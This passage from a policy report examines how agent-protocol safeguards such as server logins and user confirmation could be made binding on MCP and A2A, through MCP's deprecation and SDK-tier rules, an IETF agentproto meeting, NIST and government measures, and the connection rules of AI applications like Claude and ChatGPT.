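The policy also lets the official software kits keep a feature after it is removed from the MCP specification, and older revisions that contain the feature stay published. A dual-era client could therefore keep using it.

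The maintainers have not yet removed anything under the policy, according to the Model Context Protocol list of deprecated features. They can't remove most of the listed features before 28 July 2027. The old HTTP transport, deprecated since March 2025, has a shorter wait of three months from the policy's approval. The July revision, which introduced the twelve-month rule, also removed sessions and the opening handshake outright. The maintainers could not do that again without a year's notice, so the policy makes changes to MCP more predictable but also delays the removal of bad features.

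The policy covers removals and doesn't seem to delay new requirements, so the maintainers could presumably change user confirmation from a SHOULD to a MUST in the next revision.

### Tests, tiers and registries

Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers can enforce their rules in one way, by testing the official software kits (SDKs) that many developers build on. Tests let a computer check whether an SDK meets a requirement that the specification marks as MUST. A specification in English leaves room for interpretation, and the MCP proposal on testing reports that tests sometimes reveal disagreements between two SDKs that both supposedly comply.

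Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sorts the kits into three tiers by their test results and how well their developers maintain them. Tier 1 kits must pass every applicable test and Tier 2 kits must pass 80%, while Tier 3 has no minimum. The working group in charge may demote a Tier 1 kit if it fails any test continuously for four weeks or consistently fails to mark deprecated features. Marking these features gives developers some chance of noticing that they are being phased out.

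A Tier 1 kit must contain every feature that isn't experimental, even optional ones. MCP authorization is optional in the specification, but this rule effectively makes it mandatory to implement, in Schiller's sense, for Tier 1 kits. Developers who use such a kit and later move their server to the open internet will have authorization available. But no tier requires extensions, so even a Tier 1 kit could omit a spending cap written as an extension.

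An official Model Context Protocol (MCP) software kit that fails its tests only receives a lower rating. The kit for the programming language PHP failed 38 of the 39 scored authorization tests in an August 2026 audit, according to MCP's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*. It is in Tier 3, but anyone can still download it and build a client with it. Its developers had listed the failures in advance and made fixing them their first priority. The kit passed all 67 server tests, so its weaknesses are on the client side, where MCP puts many of its strictest login checks.

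A registry could be a stronger tool, since a server that isn't listed is harder to find. When MCP's official registry opened in September 2025, it checked that publishers controlled the names they used, and its rules allowed it to remove malware and spam, but it generally kept listing servers with security flaws. Its operators expected other directories to be more selective.

### The IETF's meeting on agent protocols

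The IETF has no authority over MCP or A2A, but it publishes most of the standards they rely on, including TLS and OAuth. In January 2026, a participant argued on the IETF blog that a standards body brings together many people's views, and that the result usually spreads further than one vendor's work.

In *Agent Communication Protocols*, Krishnan (2026) asked the IETF for a meeting on whether to form a working group, known as agentproto. The proponents, from companies such as Alibaba, China Mobile, Huawei and Nokia, wanted a protocol for long-lived sessions between agents, or between agents and tools. They also wanted a framework describing how to combine existing standards for identity, permissions and so on. They presented both as building blocks that projects such as MCP and A2A could adopt.

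IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), still a draft, record eight shows of hands at the meeting in Vienna on 23 July 2026.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
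| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

None of the votes was binding, because the IETF confirms consensus on its mailing lists. Although 124 people thought the charter's scope was wrong, 154 supported forming a group "with this charter", probably because they expected to revise it first. The chairs then invited people to do so. The last two rows, which matter more for enforcement, show that more than three times as many people offered to write or review the standard as offered to build products that use it.

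The remarks on security were discouraging. Stephen Farrell, who co-wrote the IETF's ban on TLS 1.0 and 1.1, thought the authorization information agents would have to pass along was very complicated, and that nobody had shown it could be handled safely. He suggested waiting until someone had. Cullen Jennings of Cisco, one of the proponents, agreed that some uses might be impossible to secure reasonably today, but saw this as a reason to do the work at the IETF, which is rigorous about security. Others raised problems that the charter didn't clearly cover, such as how to revoke the permissions of an agent that can no longer be reached, and how to establish who was responsible for an agent after its credentials expired.

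The proposal mostly left out safety constraints. The draft charter put the "behavioral security" of agents out of scope, and one participant objected that the protocol should at least produce records to help applications detect misuse. Krishnan expected the OAuth working group to deal with what an agent is authorised to do, but another participant said people had found OAuth a poor fit for agents. Mark Nottingham asked why building the proposed functions into a protocol was better than managing them at the endpoints, which is close to the argument for enforcing safety outside the protocol.

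Even if agentproto were chartered, the chairs said, it could coordinate with MCP and A2A but not direct them. One participant asked why those communities would rebuild their products on a new IETF session protocol when they already managed sessions and context at scale. MCP was also about to remove sessions. There was some goodwill, however, since someone from MCP had proposed changes to the charter.

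IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* had no charter at the time of the meeting, and it is unclear whether it has one now. In November 2026, the agenda for an IETF meeting about auditing listed agentproto as related work alongside four established working groups. This may be a sign of progress, but it doesn't confirm that agentproto has a charter. No approved charter text seems to set any requirements for agent protocols yet.

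Getting a charter can be slow. Another proposed group would work on how a client finds an agent and learns its properties, including which communication protocols it supports, before contacting it. IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) records that on 31 August one member of the IESG blocked the charter from going out for external review because he couldn't see what its limits on scope excluded. The charter otherwise had enough support to proceed. This kind of scrutiny tends to produce clearer standards, but it takes time that MCP's maintainers don't need to spend.

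Two existing groups show what the IETF can and can't contribute. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes one whose standard lets publishers state whether AI systems may use their content, but provides no way to enforce this or check compliance. The other is developing a way for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites. Anyone who runs a website could enforce this second standard by refusing visitors that don't prove their identity.

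### Governments

NIST began work on agent standards in early 2026. In January its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for advice on securing AI agents. In February it launched an initiative to support industry standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. A NIST concept paper from the same month proposed a project on how organisations should identify agents and control their access, and listed MCP and OAuth among the standards to consider.

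None of this is binding. NIST doesn't regulate companies, and the NSA's guide to MCP is only advice for most of its readers. Government agencies and national laboratories have joined the Agentic AI Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026), but as members they can only influence its decisions.

Governments can do more with their own systems. In October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to offer STARTTLS on their mail servers, use HTTPS and HSTS on their websites, and switch off SSL 2.0, SSL 3.0 and RC4. Most deadlines were a few months away. The order applied only to agencies, but companies that ran systems for them had to comply too. A similar order could require a login on every MCP server that holds government data, without any change to MCP itself. No such order appears to exist yet for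 MCP or A2A.

Some laws apply to agents without mentioning their protocols. Since 2019, EU rules have required banks to check a customer's identity in two independent ways for most online payments, and to tie the customer's approval to the exact amount and recipient. Small payments and some others are exempt. The requirement applies whether a person or an agent starts the payment, and whichever protocol the agent uses. The IETF blog post raised the question of how an agent booking a restaurant would pass such a check on a credit card. Although the check is an obstacle for the agent's developer, it gives the customer a confirmation step that the agent can't skip.

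The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Once the requirement applies, a company could meet it through a protocol, its application or its working procedures. Most agents that shop or write code probably won't count as high-risk.

### What the large AI applications require

The makers of large AI applications could make a protection binding by refusing to connect without it, much as browsers required encryption for HTTP/2 and dropped old versions of TLS. Claude's directory alone listed more than 950 MCP servers in July 2026, and millions of people used them every day, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A company that wants those users has a strong reason to follow the directory's rules.

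In 2025, Anthropic's rules for servers were already stricter than MCP in some respects. A server that needed a login had to use OAuth, although MCP only recommends its OAuth scheme. Each tool had to carry the annotations that applied to it, which MCP leaves optional. Anthropic also rejected servers that transferred money on a user's behalf.

However, a server didn't need a login at all. Users could also connect Claude to servers outside the directory, including ones without a login, and ChatGPT accepted such servers too. Neither application therefore did for authentication what browsers had done for encryption. This is understandable, since many servers without a login have nothing to protect. Anthropic also promotes the new revision partly for its "lower-friction" experience, and refusing connections would add a lot of friction for users.

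ChatGPT's treatment of annotations in 2025 was a better model. It treated any tool without a read-only label as one that might change something, and by default it asked the user before running it. A server's developer who wanted fewer prompts therefore had to add the label, though the check still relied on the label being true.

Companies that control a whole device have even more power. Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, uses A2A to hand tasks to the agents inside apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation also says that WeChat's connection to such assistants uses "dual authorization", but doesn't explain who authorises what. Huawei could require dual authorization for every app on its platform, and developers would have to comply or lose access to the assistant.

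### Speed, independence and power

| Body | Speed | Independence | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP's maintainers | Votes every two weeks; revisions three to eight months apart so far | Seats belong to individuals, but they may work for companies that use MCP | Can demote a software kit, but not stop a product |
| A2A's steering committee | A majority vote | Eight companies with products at stake | Controls the specification and official extensions |
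| IETF | Many months to form a group, and usually years to finish a standard | Open to anyone, with no single company in control | None over MCP or A2A |
| NIST | Months for guidance | No products to sell | None by itself |
| Lawmakers and regulators | Usually years for a law, months for an order to agencies | Independent of vendors, though open to lobbying | Fines, and conditions on government systems |
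| Makers of large AI applications | One product update | Low, since refusing connections costs them users | Can refuse any server |

The bodies that could make a protection binding fastest are also the least independent. This matters less for a protection like server logins, because an AI application can detect whether a server requires a login, and the application's maker has a reason to care if the server leaks its users' data. The makers of Claude and ChatGPT could require logins for sensitive servers fairly quickly, ideally together, so that users had no reason to switch.

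User confirmation is different because the AI application itself has to provide it, and the application's maker won't refuse to connect to its own product. MCP's maintainers could require it with a MUST in the specification, but if a vendor preferred fewer prompts, the only outsiders able to insist on confirmation would be a regulator, a large customer with a contract and the right to inspect the product, or a bank that asks its customer directly to confirm.
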